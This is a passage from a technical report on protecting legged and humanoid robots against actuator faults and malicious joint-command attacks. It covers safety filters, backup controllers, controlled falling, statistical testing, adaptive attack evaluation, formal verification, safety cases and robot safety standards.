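Catching the 30 percent error in the knee requires a check on the balance of the whole robot. One way is a safety filter, a program between the policy and the drives that changes a command only when the command would lead to danger. Sabouri describes a version based on a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the robot is safe. The filter picks the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

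dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0

Suppose the robot must not tilt by more than 0.4 radian, h is the remaining margin and α is 5 per second. At a tilt of 0.3 radian, the margin is 0.1 radian, so the tilt may grow by at most αh, or 0.5 radian per second. At 0.38 radian, the limit falls to 0.1 radian per second. Motors can't change the speed of a tilting body instantly, so a practical h has to include that speed too.

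Sabouri writes that with such a filter, malicious commands could push the robot no further than the edge of the safe region. This holds only if the filter has trustworthy sensor readings and a good model of the robot, and can override any command to the drives. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of safety methods for AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, warns that the filter and the planner can both fail if they use the same corrupted data.

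Filters work on real legged robots in normal conditions. The one in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) adjusted the 12 joint targets of a walking policy so that a Unitree Go2 could jump a gap, land and stay safe afterwards. Its developers also tested it in simulation against pushes of up to 30 newtons from an opponent trained to disrupt it. But *Shield-Loco* (2026), which presents another filter, notes that learned safety methods remain vulnerable in situations outside their training, and a joint attack may well be one.

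The Simplex architecture replaces all of the policy's commands when necessary. It combines a high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller drives the motors. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the monitor and safe controller ran on the same chip as the neural network, but a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) isolated them from it. Only the side running the monitor and safe controller could access the motors and the sensors used for safety.

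They first tried this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The monitor calculated

V = xᵀPx

where x contains the two angles and two speeds of the machine. The researchers chose the matrix P so that the safe controller could recover from any state with V below 1. When V reached 1, the safe controller took over, and it handed control back only when V had dropped below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. In the slowest case, it took 3.98 milliseconds to send the state to the neural network and get a command back, out of a control period of 4 milliseconds. That leaves almost no slack, although a policy that updates 50 times a second has five times as long.

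The second machine was a wheeled rover with a laser scanner. Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's output, which is the same kind of error as Otomo's joint multiplier with δ = 1. The safe side cut the speed to 1.5 or 1 metre per second when a wall was near, and the rover finished its course without a collision. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack, since nobody tried to break through the hypervisor. Isolating the two sides also took up two of the rover's processor cores, and dividing the sensors and network ports between them took a lot of work.

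A walking robot's backup controller has to keep it balanced, since the robot can't simply stop as a rover can, and it has to take over early. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) therefore puts a buffer inside the safe region. If the safety limit on a quantity is c, the backup takes over at η × c, with η between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the tilt limit is 0.4 radian, the body is tipping at 1 radian per second and the total delay is 0.1 seconds. The robot tips another 0.1 radian before the backup has any effect, so the backup must take over at 0.3 radian or earlier. This means η can be at most 0.75, and less if the body needs room to slow down.

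Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* that a fixed model-based backup becomes unreliable when the terrain no longer matches its model. Their backup for a simulated Go2 updates its model from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. This makes sense for ice or sand, but it makes the backup more dependent on readings that an intruder might falsify.

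There is some evidence that a takeover can work on a physical quadruped. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a recovery policy took over whenever a second policy, still learning tasks such as balancing on two legs, was about to become unsafe. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. Mao and colleagues also report experiments on a real quadruped. In both projects the danger came from an inexperienced policy, which makes mistakes but does not search for states from which the backup will fail.

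The rule for returning control to the learned policy also needs to change when the threat is an intruder. If the monitor returns control as soon as the robot is steady, the intruder gets unlimited attempts. On the rover, a person had to acknowledge a safety stop before the neural network could drive again. A legged robot could use the same rule after it has settled into a stable stance.

### Falling with less damage

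A robot that can't stay upright can still soften its fall by descending in a controlled way. Sabouri cites work by Zhang and others in which robots hit the ground about three times as fast in uncontrolled falls as in controlled descents. For the same moving mass, that is about nine times the kinetic energy.

The simplest method is damping, in which each motor resists movement but doesn't try to hold a position. Meng and colleagues used a damping gain of 10 newton-metres per radian per second, at which a knee under a load of 20 newton-metres folds at about 2 radians per second instead of collapsing freely. A drive could do this without the main computer, for instance whenever valid commands stop arriving. In simulated falls of a Unitree G1, the average peak contact force was 3,138 newtons with damping, compared with 4,036 when the walking policy kept running.

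Meng and colleagues' SafeFall system uses one network to predict when a fall has become unavoidable and a second to move the joints to spread the impact and protect the head and hands. On the real G1, it reduced peak impulse by 22 percent compared with damping, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds. The much larger reductions in contact force, to 1,279 newtons, and in joint torque come from simulation.

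The predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and mistook 0.06 percent of stable moments for a fall. At 50 checks per second, that is about one false alarm every 33 seconds if a single reading triggers the system, although the errors probably cluster around near-falls. The real robot had no false alarms in a series of controlled pushes. A deliberate takeover that drops a healthy robot twice a minute would be unacceptable, so the false alarm rate in long, ordinary use matters more than the rate in a short test.

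SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes staircases, where a fall is most dangerous. It also protects only the robot, because its training penalised blows to the robot's head and hands and taught it to brace with its elbows, but included no bystanders.

*FAITH* (2026) is closer to what bystanders need. Its controller lets a G1 recover from a light push and, when it can't recover, fall away from a protected area. The demonstrations used boxes in place of people and produced no statistics on harm. The laser scanner updates ten times a second, so a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 cm between scans.

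A robot may also have to choose between recovering and falling. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) tested a system for this on the LimX Oli humanoid during acrobatics. When the researchers triggered each response by hand, the robot returned to a stance in 17 of 19 trials and protected its head and hands in 12 of 16 falls. With automatic switching, set to intervene more readily than usual, 15 of 18 trials succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the robot's joints were healthy. A joint attack that continues during the fall would disturb the protective movements unless the fall controller has its own path to the drives.

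### Keeping people out of reach

Keeping people at a distance from the robot protects them whatever causes it to fall. A lower speed limit also helps, since slowing a 50 kg quadruped from 3 to 1.5 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 225 to 56 joules. A lower limit does little to reduce the energy a standing humanoid releases when it falls.

The required distance depends on how far the robot and the person can move before the robot lands. Suppose a humanoid 1.3 metres tall walks at 1 metre per second, its sensors need 0.1 seconds to detect a problem, and it takes 0.5 seconds to fall. It can travel 0.6 metres in that time, and its body can reach another 1.3 metres when it lands. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second adds 0.9 metres, for a total of 2.8 metres. Outstretched arms or a running child would increase the distance.

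Software can enforce the distance by slowing the robot as people approach, much like the zones around the rover. An intruder who controls the main computer can disable this unless a separate safety controller reads the scanner and enforces the speed limit. A barrier has no software to attack, though it must be strong enough to stop the robot. One might have prevented the injury at the museum in Xiangyang. But a robot behind a barrier cannot work among people, which is the main selling point of many humanoids.

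### Isolating the network and installing updates

Owners can isolate a robot themselves. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree users to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. This removes most of the routes an outsider could use, but an infected phone or laptop that the owner connects to the same network could still reach the robot. Isolation also blocks automatic updates, so somebody has to download each update on another computer, check it and install it by hand. Without those updates, the robot keeps flaws like UniBLEed, which an attacker who gets onto its network can still use.

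Encrypting the operator's link adds about 1 to 3 milliseconds per message, according to Sabouri. Setting up a new secure connection takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, though resuming an old one can take less than 10. The longer delay is harmless if the robot's own computer handles balance. If the policy runs on a separate server at 50 Hz, the robot misses five to seven joint targets in a row during a full reconnection.

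### What each safeguard covers

The table assumes that the separate safety controller has its own sensors and can overrule the main computer.

| Safeguard | Actuator fault | Outsider on the network | Root access to the main computer | Tampered drive firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive limits | Prevent some overloads, not falls | Limit violent movements | Limit violent movements if the computer can't change them | Fail unless built into the hardware |
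| Authenticated joint commands | No effect | Block forged commands | No effect | No effect |
| Signed firmware | No effect | Blocks altered updates | Blocks altered code at the next restart | Blocks it if each drive checks signatures |
| Separate safety controller | Helps if the other joints can balance the robot | Can replace bad commands | Can replace bad commands | Little help, as its commands pass through the same drives |
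| Learned falling | Helps if enough joints work | Helps if its commands get through | Helps only on a separate controller | Unreliable |
| Speed and separation limits | Protect people | Protect people if the sensors are secure | Need a separate controller or a barrier | A barrier still works |
| Network isolation and updates | No effect | Keep most outsiders away | Make a break-in harder, but don't help afterwards | Make remote tampering harder |

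Tampered drive firmware is the hardest threat to guard against because nearly every safeguard acts through the drives. A safety controller could cut their power with a separate switch, but this would make a walking robot fall, which the controller is supposed to prevent. The most useful protections are therefore firmware signature checks in each drive and keeping the robot away from people.

### What manufacturers document and how mature the defences are

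Sabouri's survey of quadrupeds reports more documented security measures for Boston Dynamics' Spot than for its competitors. The company claims that Spot encrypts its communications, gives each robot its own keys, checks certificates on both ends of a connection and runs signed firmware. Sabouri relied on public documents and didn't test these claims. He found ANYmal's security documentation too proprietary for a confident rating, so he used cautious lower bounds. He also notes that Xiaomi's CyberDog came with the default password "123". Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most of its fixes, but this is also a manufacturer's claim. The survey doesn't assess Agility Robotics' Digit, which is a humanoid.

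He also rates the maturity of 23 defences on NASA's technology readiness scale, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). He made the ratings alone and describes them as informed estimates. The ratings most relevant here are as follows.

| Defence | Rating | Basis or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted communication | 9 | Spot uses it |
| Authentication of users and devices | 9 | Spot uses it, but certificates take work to manage |
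| Network segmentation | 9 | Standard IT practice |
| Signed firmware | 8 | Spot uses it |
| Encryption for small processors | 6 | No tests on robotic workloads |
| Learned intrusion detection | 5 | No data sets from quadrupeds |
| Runtime verification | 4 | About 2 for quadrupeds |
| Zero-trust architecture | 3 | Demonstrated only on industrial arms |

Runtime verification checks live signals against written rules, such as that a swinging foot should carry almost no weight. In a zero-trust architecture, every program, even one running inside the robot, has to prove its identity and permissions.

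A high rating means that the technology works somewhere, but a particular robot may not use it. ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, can encrypt and authenticate messages, but Sabouri writes that laboratories and small organisations often leave these features off because somebody has to issue, renew and revoke the certificates.

The survey's overall measure of readiness overstates how ready defences against joint attacks are. Sabouri divides the rating of the most mature defence against each class of attack by 7, the level he considers necessary for deployment, and counts any result of 1 or more as ready. Defences against attacks on control signals score 9/7, or 1.29, because authentication is rated 9. However, authentication is useless against an intruder who already has root access. Drive limits and a separate safety controller could still help at that point, but they aren't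 among the 23 defences he rated.

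## Testing whether a defence holds

A high readiness rating means only that a defence has worked somewhere. To find out whether it works on a particular robot, engineers have to attack that robot with the defence running and record what happens. They can easily overestimate the defence by measuring the wrong thing or by choosing attacks it happens to handle well.

### What to measure

Most of the simulations described so far report average reward. This is a poor measure of safety because an attacker can lower it without toppling the robot, as Shi and colleagues found. Four other measures reflect the danger more directly.

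The first measure is the share of attempts that end in a fall. Testers need to define a fall in advance, because it isn't obvious when a tethered robot has fallen. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, hit a real Digit humanoid in the chest with an air-powered ram. A loose tether to an overhead rail kept the robot from reaching the floor, so they judged each fall from the operator's observation and the recorded motion. A numerical rule, such as a tilt of more than 45 degrees, would leave less to judgement.

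Time to failure, counted from the start of the attack, shows whether a backup controller could have helped. A robot can probably lower itself under control if it stays up for three seconds, but probably not if it falls within half a second. If a ten-second trial ends without a fall, the result is "at least ten seconds", since the robot might have fallen later.

Contact force and impulse measure how hard the robot lands or hits something. Two policies may fall equally often even though one drops onto its knees and the other throws out an arm. The ram that hit Digit came from an injury research laboratory and had previously struck crash-test dummies. Placing a dummy with sensors next to a falling robot would give better evidence about injury to bystanders than measuring the force on the robot's own head.

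The last measure is the smallest perturbation that causes a fall. Shi and colleagues measured this for pushes in simulation by training an attacker that was given the maximum force it could use, then lowering that maximum until the robot survived. A policy trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than one trained without them, and further training under attack increased that force again. The measured force is only an upper limit on the robot's safety margin, because a better attacker might topple the robot with less force.

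Testers should state the size of a disturbance using a quantity they control. Weng and colleagues argue for measuring an impact by the ram's momentum instead of the force, because the force depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on how the robot reacts. Joint attacks raise the same problem, so testers should give the torque error that the attack causes before the joint moves, in newton-metres.

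Testing each attack strength once isn't enough. With its manufacturer's controller, Digit fell when the ram hit it at 3.89 metres per second but recovered from a hit at 4.23. With another controller, it recovered at 3.214 and fell at 3.216. Weng and colleagues let the phase of the stride vary from hit to hit, which may explain some of this. They considered it unfair to force the robot into a particular phase, which is reasonable for accidental knocks. But an attacker may wait for the worst phase, so a test of joint attacks has to trigger them at chosen moments in the stride.

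### A thousand trials without a fall

The same simulated robot can pass a long series of random tests and fail every deliberate one. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple policy that walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. They pushed the body with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 100 newtons to one side, using four standard tests:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
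- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. An attacking network with the same force limits made it fall every time.

If a robot gets through 1,000 independent trials without a fall, its chance of falling in each trial could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If that chance is p, the robot survives n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit on p, which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It isn't clear whether Shi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each test or 1,000 in total. If they ran 250 for each kind of push, the limit for each kind is 1.2 percent.

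The limit of 0.3 percent for random pushes is compatible with a 100 percent success rate for an attacker who chooses the pushes. If a robot falls only when five pushes in a row each come from the right one of eight directions, a random series will make it fall about once in 33,000 attempts, so 1,000 trials would produce no falls 97 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the sequence can make the robot fall on every attempt.

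The attacking network could change its push at every control step. The standard tests held each push constant, changed it every two seconds or applied it once, so more trials would not have produced a rapidly changing sequence. Similarly, if a test of random joint errors holds each multiplier constant for a whole walk, its results provide no statistical limit on errors that change with the stride.

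### Failures per hour

For a robot in service, the failure rate per hour is usually the more useful number. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which is 5 percent when λT is about 3. To show at 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, its manufacturer therefore needs about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000. The table follows the figures in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015).

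| Claim | Needed without a failure, 95% confidence | Needed without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10 attempts fail | 30 attempts | 46 attempts |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts fail | 300 attempts | 460 attempts |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts fail | 3,000 attempts | 4,600 attempts |
| Less than one failure in a million hours | 3 million hours | 4.6 million hours |

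Stricter targets would take too long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level that designers of life-critical systems have aimed for. Observing a single failure would take about ten billion hours of testing, or more than a million years if only one copy of the system were running.

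Multiplying the failure rates of a policy and its backup gives the rate of falls only if their failures are independent. In that case, a policy that fails once in 1,000 hours, with a backup that fails in one takeover out of 1,000, would lead to one fall in a million hours. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment for separately written programs at such low failure rates. A policy and its backup may both fail on the same ice, and an attacker would look for a state that defeats both.

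Simulation can supply the test hours quickly. Training the H1-2's expert policy used 4,096 simulated robots. Running in parallel at normal speed, that many would complete about three million hours in a month. But the result applies only to the floors, motors and faults in the simulator.

Ladkin insists on a similar condition for real operating records, which is that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. His example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The past records don't contain that combination, so the software looks reliable. If a new user's equipment occasionally sends the combination, the software fails, although the inputs are otherwise identical. In a footnote he adds that a malicious insider who knew the combination could make the software fail almost continually. A joint attack breaks the condition in the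 same way, because the attacker picks inputs that ordinary operation rarely or never produces.

The records must also include every failure. If an operator steadies a wobbling robot by hand and nobody writes it down, the failure rate will look too low.

### Finding the conditions in which a robot is safe

A single failure rate also hides where the failures happen. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, instead map the conditions in which a simulated robot stays up. Their program divides the conditions, such as present speed and requested speed, into a grid and starts walks from random points on it. If the robot falls, the program removes that point and the points connected to it. It stops when N walks in a row succeed without changing the map, where

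N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Here ε is the failure probability to rule out and 1 − β is the confidence. For an ε of 2 percent and 99.9 percent confidence, N is 342. In three sets of tests on one Digit controller, the whole process took 619 walks on average, each lasting ten seconds or less.

The maps showed weaknesses that a few demonstrations could miss. With one controller, the two-legged robot Cassie stayed upright when the requested speed changed slowly or very rapidly, but fell at rates in between. With another, it stayed upright in 100 trials that combined a push from the front or back with one from the left, but fell in 5 out of 10 when the sideways push came from the right.

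Mapping joint errors this way is much harder because each added condition multiplies the number of grid points. Five possible errors at each of twelve joints give 244 million points, before counting speeds or floors. The guarantee also allows failures in up to 2 percent of random starts within the safe region, and an attacker could target those starts. Such a map is a good way to decide where a robot should be allowed to work, but it doesn't show whether the robot can resist an intruder there.

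### Attack, retrain and attack again

Testing a defence against an intruder requires a new search for the worst case each time the defence changes. Engineers attack the policy, retrain it under that attack and then train a new attacker against the retrained policy, as Shi and colleagues did with ANYmal. Ayabe and colleagues retrained their policy but did not train a new attacker against it.

The cycle ends when new searches stop finding falls, but they may have missed a weakness. If each search has an even chance of finding an existing weakness, five independent searches will all miss it about 3 percent of the time. But if all five use a method that can't produce the damaging pattern, they will all miss it every time. Shi and colleagues suggest starting from different random weights or rewarding the attacker for different kinds of failure. Changing the search method as well would be safer.

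Testers can check the search itself by planting a weakness for it to find. They could train a policy without ever weakening the robot's left knee, much as Shi and colleagues left sideways pushes out of one policy's training. If the search can't make that robot fall, its failure against the real policy is very weak evidence that the defence holds.

### What happened to defences for image recognition

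In image recognition, defences that passed their designers' tests have often turned out to be weak. Image classifiers can mistake one object for another after pixel changes too small to notice. Many researchers proposed defences, tested them against the attacks then available and reported good results.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Most attacks calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. Seven of the defences made this calculation useless, for instance by adding a processing step with no meaningful slope, but left the underlying weakness in place. Athalye and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial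 training did not depend on making the gradient useless, and their attacks did not disprove its claims, although one adversarially trained network classified only 47 percent of the attacked images correctly.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had already been tested this way, and broke every one with existing techniques. Some of the original testers had reused an attack designed for a different defence. Others had given the attack an objective that didn't match real failure, so even a perfect search could have missed a way to break the defence. The reward-lowering attacker that left the robot standing had the same flaw. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training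 against a weak attack doesn't protect a network from a stronger one.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated because each defence needs its own analysis. For a legged robot, the test should pit the attacker against the whole system, including the fault detector, the safety filter and the backup controller, and reward it for making the robot fall before the system reacts. An attack designed against the policy alone may trigger an alarm that a better attack would avoid.

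Athalye and colleagues list signs that a search is failing. They warn that the list may be incomplete, but most of it also applies to joint attacks.

| Warning sign | Equivalent in a joint-attack test |
|---|---|
| Random sampling succeeds where the search fails | Random joint errors cause falls that the search didn't find |
| A larger limit doesn't help the attack | Doubling the allowed error causes no more falls |
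| An unlimited attack sometimes fails | The robot "survives" when the attacker may set every torque to zero |
| An attack that can't see the network beats one that can | Differential evolution beats an attack that uses the policy's weights |

The second sign, fewer falls under a larger attack limit, shows a faulty search only if the tester searches for the best attack at each limit. An attacker allowed errors of up to 20 percent can still choose one of 10 percent, so raising the limit can't weaken the best possible attack. If the measured number of falls clearly drops, the search has missed a stronger attack. When a tester instead scales up one fixed attack, the robot may cope better with the larger version, as Digit did with the faster ram.

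Adaptive testing remains the standard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents a defence for image networks against attackers who see only the output scores. It also tests the defence against an attacker modified to sometimes accept a worse candidate, which helps it escape the traps the defence creates. Differential evolution never accepts a worse candidate, so a similar change might be worth trying on robots.

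Attacking a robot is harder than attacking an image network. Each attempt takes a simulated walk, the results are noisy, and an error's effect may appear only several steps later. These problems give some protection against real attackers, but they also hinder testers, so a failed search for attacks on a robot is probably weaker evidence that a defence holds than a failed search on an image network.

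### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification aims to prove that no input within a given range can cause a failure, without searching for one that does. The simplest method for a neural network is to pass ranges through it instead of single numbers. If a unit calculates max(0, 2x − y), with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this through every layer gives a range that certainly contains the final output. This range is often too wide, because the method doesn't account for how the units depend on each other. A verifier can tighten it by splitting the problem into cases, but each such unit has two cases, so the number of combinations can double with each added unit.

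A proof of this sort could show that a three-degree error in the tilt reading never shifts the knee's target by more than a certain amount. But a joint attack changes the command after it leaves the network, so a proof that the robot withstands one must also include the robot's mechanics.

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of the sets contains a state in which the robot has fallen, the robot can't fall during the period the sets cover, at least in the model. Verisig and ReachNN, two tools cited in the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), do this for machines controlled by neural networks. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) trains the controller to be easier to verify. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning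 and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses reachability analysis when the model of the machine is itself a neural network.

The usual test problems, such as pendulums, cars and drones, have far fewer state variables than a legged robot. A drone with twelve state variables is one of the larger problems. A quadruped with twelve driven joints has 36, of which twelve describe the body's position, orientation and velocities and 24 describe the joint angles and speeds. There seems to be no published proof that a full-size legged robot under a learned policy stays upright, even without an attack.

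One reason is that every calculated set is a little larger than the true one, and the excess accumulates. If each step adds 10 percent to the width, an uncertainty of 0.1 degree grows to about 12 degrees after one second at 50 steps per second. The set may soon include falls that could never happen, and then the proof fails even if the robot is safe.

Ground contact makes this worse. When a foot touches down, the force on it jumps from zero to perhaps 100 newtons. If the set of possible foot heights includes both just above the ground and touching it, the verifier has to follow both cases. Four feet give up to 16 combinations at each step, and slipping adds more.

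A proof also depends on its model, but it can allow for a stated amount of model error, and it can expose design mistakes even when the model is rough. Weng and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they argue that verification is either unnecessary, because engineers with an accurate model could design a safe robot directly, or inapplicable to the real robot, because the model is inaccurate. Someone still has to measure the real error, though, and friction on an unknown floor is hard to bound.

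For now, proofs are most useful for the small programs around the policy. A verifier can check that a drive never accepts an unsigned command, or that the monitor switches to the backup whenever the tilt exceeds its limit. Engineers still have to test whether the backup then keeps the robot upright.

### A test protocol

There seems to be no standard test for joint attacks on legged robots, but the experiments described so far suggest a workable one. Before the test starts, the engineers write down which joints the attacker can alter, by how many newton-metres, how quickly, and with what knowledge of the robot. They also specify the speeds, floors and loads, the definition of a fall, and the exact software version. The limits on the joint changes should come from measurements on worn and hot actuators for accidental faults, and from the largest error that the safeguards outside the policy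 let through for an intruder.

In simulation, the engineers first run at least 3,000 walks with random faults for each main condition. If the robot never falls, this supports a claim that its fall rate under those faults is below 0.1 percent. They then use at least three different methods to search for the worst joint errors against the complete defended system. The searches should include errors that change with the stride, motors at their torque limit, and joint errors combined with a slightly false tilt reading. A team that did not build the defence should run the searches, and should check that they can find a deliberately planted weakness. Each successful attack has to work again with slightly different masses, friction and delays, because it may only be exploiting a quirk of the simulator.

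Testers then run the strongest attacks on a real robot attached to a slack overhead rope. They mix these attacks in random order with random errors of the same size and with undisturbed walks, and the person judging the falls should not know which condition is being run. The testers start well below the strength that caused falls in simulation and increase it in steps, making repeated attempts at each step. Sixty attempts without a fall at one setting support a claim that the fall rate for that attack is below 5 percent. If the robot falls at a much smaller error than the simulated one did, the simulator is wrong and the search must be repeated with a better model.

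To protect the robot, Weng and colleagues stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. The controller that reached this limit first therefore received only 9 of the 36 impacts. Where the rope makes falls harmless, giving each controller a fixed number of attempts allows a fairer comparison. The rope also prevents a real landing, so measuring contact forces requires separate drops onto padding and next to a dummy.

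Field trials come last and measure how often the robot falls, nearly falls or raises a false alarm in ordinary work. People stay outside the separation distance, and nobody attacks the robot while the public is nearby. If ten robots work eight hours a day and complete 3,000 hours without a fall, which takes 38 days, the result supports a claim of less than one fall in 1,000 hours. In a closed area, security testers should also try to break into a complete robot and reach its joints, because the earlier stages assume that an intruder has already done so.

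If the manufacturer retrains the policy, the hours and attempts collected with the old one no longer count towards these claims. The new policy needs new searches in simulation and a new series on the rope before the manufacturer installs it on customers' robots.

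## What standards, law and a safety case require

Sixty attempts on a rope without a fall are evidence about one attack on one version of a policy. To use that result to justify putting a robot among people, engineers must connect it to the injuries they are trying to prevent. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

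A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours on this site". The evidence might be a test record, a calculation or an inspection. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A trial of 3,000 hours without a fall supports that claim only if the floors, loads and software in the trial match those on the site.

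Writing the safety argument down makes its mistakes easier for outsiders to find, but the argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the safety case full of errors and attributed them partly to a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A manufacturer assessing a robot it wants to sell could easily make the same assumption.

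### When an attack can cause the injury

Engineers often estimate a risk by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a 50 kg quadruped inspects a plant where people also work. It falls once in 1,000 hours, a worker is within its reach 1 percent of the time, and one in ten falls within reach of a worker causes an injury. If these are independent, the rate of injuries is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per hour

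Ten such robots working eight hours a day would injure someone about once in 34 years.

This calculation fails if an intruder can make the robot fall, because the intruder can wait until a worker is within reach. The 1 percent then becomes 100 percent, and a single successful attack has at least a one in ten chance of injuring someone. The safety case also needs claims about what an intruder can do. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) discusses how security problems can undermine an existing safety case and argues against treating safety and security as separate subjects.

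Security evidence also goes out of date faster than reliability evidence. A gearbox's failure rate usually changes little from one month to the next, but a difficult break-in may become as easy as running a downloaded program once somebody publishes a flaw.

IEC 62443, a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines security levels by the kind of attacker they protect against. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills. Levels 3 and 4 assume sophisticated attackers who know industrial control systems, with moderate resources at level 3 and extensive ones at level 4. The owner divides a plant into zones, sets a target level for each and controls the connections between them. A robot's drives could be in a stricter zone than the operator's tablet. A working UniPwn program is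 public, so a level 2 attacker could probably use it against an unpatched robot. The standards don't cover balance, so a robot could meet level 4 and still fall because of a hot motor.

### Guidance for learned and autonomous systems

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), known as AMLAS, divides the safety argument for a learned component into six stages. Engineers first decide which safety requirements depend on the component, then translate these into requirements they can test on it. Next they justify the training data and the training method. They verify the component on data its developers didn't use, and finally check it inside the complete system.

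For a walking policy, the requirement "the robot must not fall on a worker" might become "with torque errors of up to 6 newton-metres at any joint, the body never tilts by more than 0.4 radian". The AMLAS stage on training data fits reinforcement learning badly because there is no fixed data set. The simulator generates the data, and the policy's behaviour determines which situations occur in it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie et al., 2025) adapted AMLAS to this kind of training, using a wheeled vehicle as the example. For a legged robot, the engineers would have to justify the simulator, for instance by comparing its joint torques with those of real motors, including worn ones.

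UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products. It covers the whole product and was written mainly for self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no maximum failure rate. Manufacturers must also monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim may be false. Suppose the safety case claims less than one fall in 1,000 hours, but the robots fall three times in their first 500. If the claim were true, three or more falls would occur in at most about 1.4 percent of 500-hour periods. The manufacturer should then withdraw the claim and investigate.

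### Standards for robots that can fall over

Existing robot standards don't properly cover legged robots in workplaces. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial settings.

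The current ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so a safe robot still needs a safe installation. It doesn't apply where the public has access. This edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where security affects safety. ISO 13482 is a closer fit for a robot in a home or shop. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots and includes requirements against overturning, but it was not written for machines that collapse when they lose power.

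A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill the industrial part of the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*) that publication was planned for about May 2028 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved. She said the standard has to address a new risk, falls after a loss of power. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European and German standard.

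The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it covers a quadruped that navigates a plant on its own but not the same machine under continuous remote control. The draft also excludes places open to the public, where most of the accidents of 2025 and 2026 happened.

The right way to stop a legged robot depends on what happens when its power is cut. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on. A standing quadruped falls in a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop it can lie down on its belly before the power is cut, provided enough joints still work.

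### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of a control system by how often they fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
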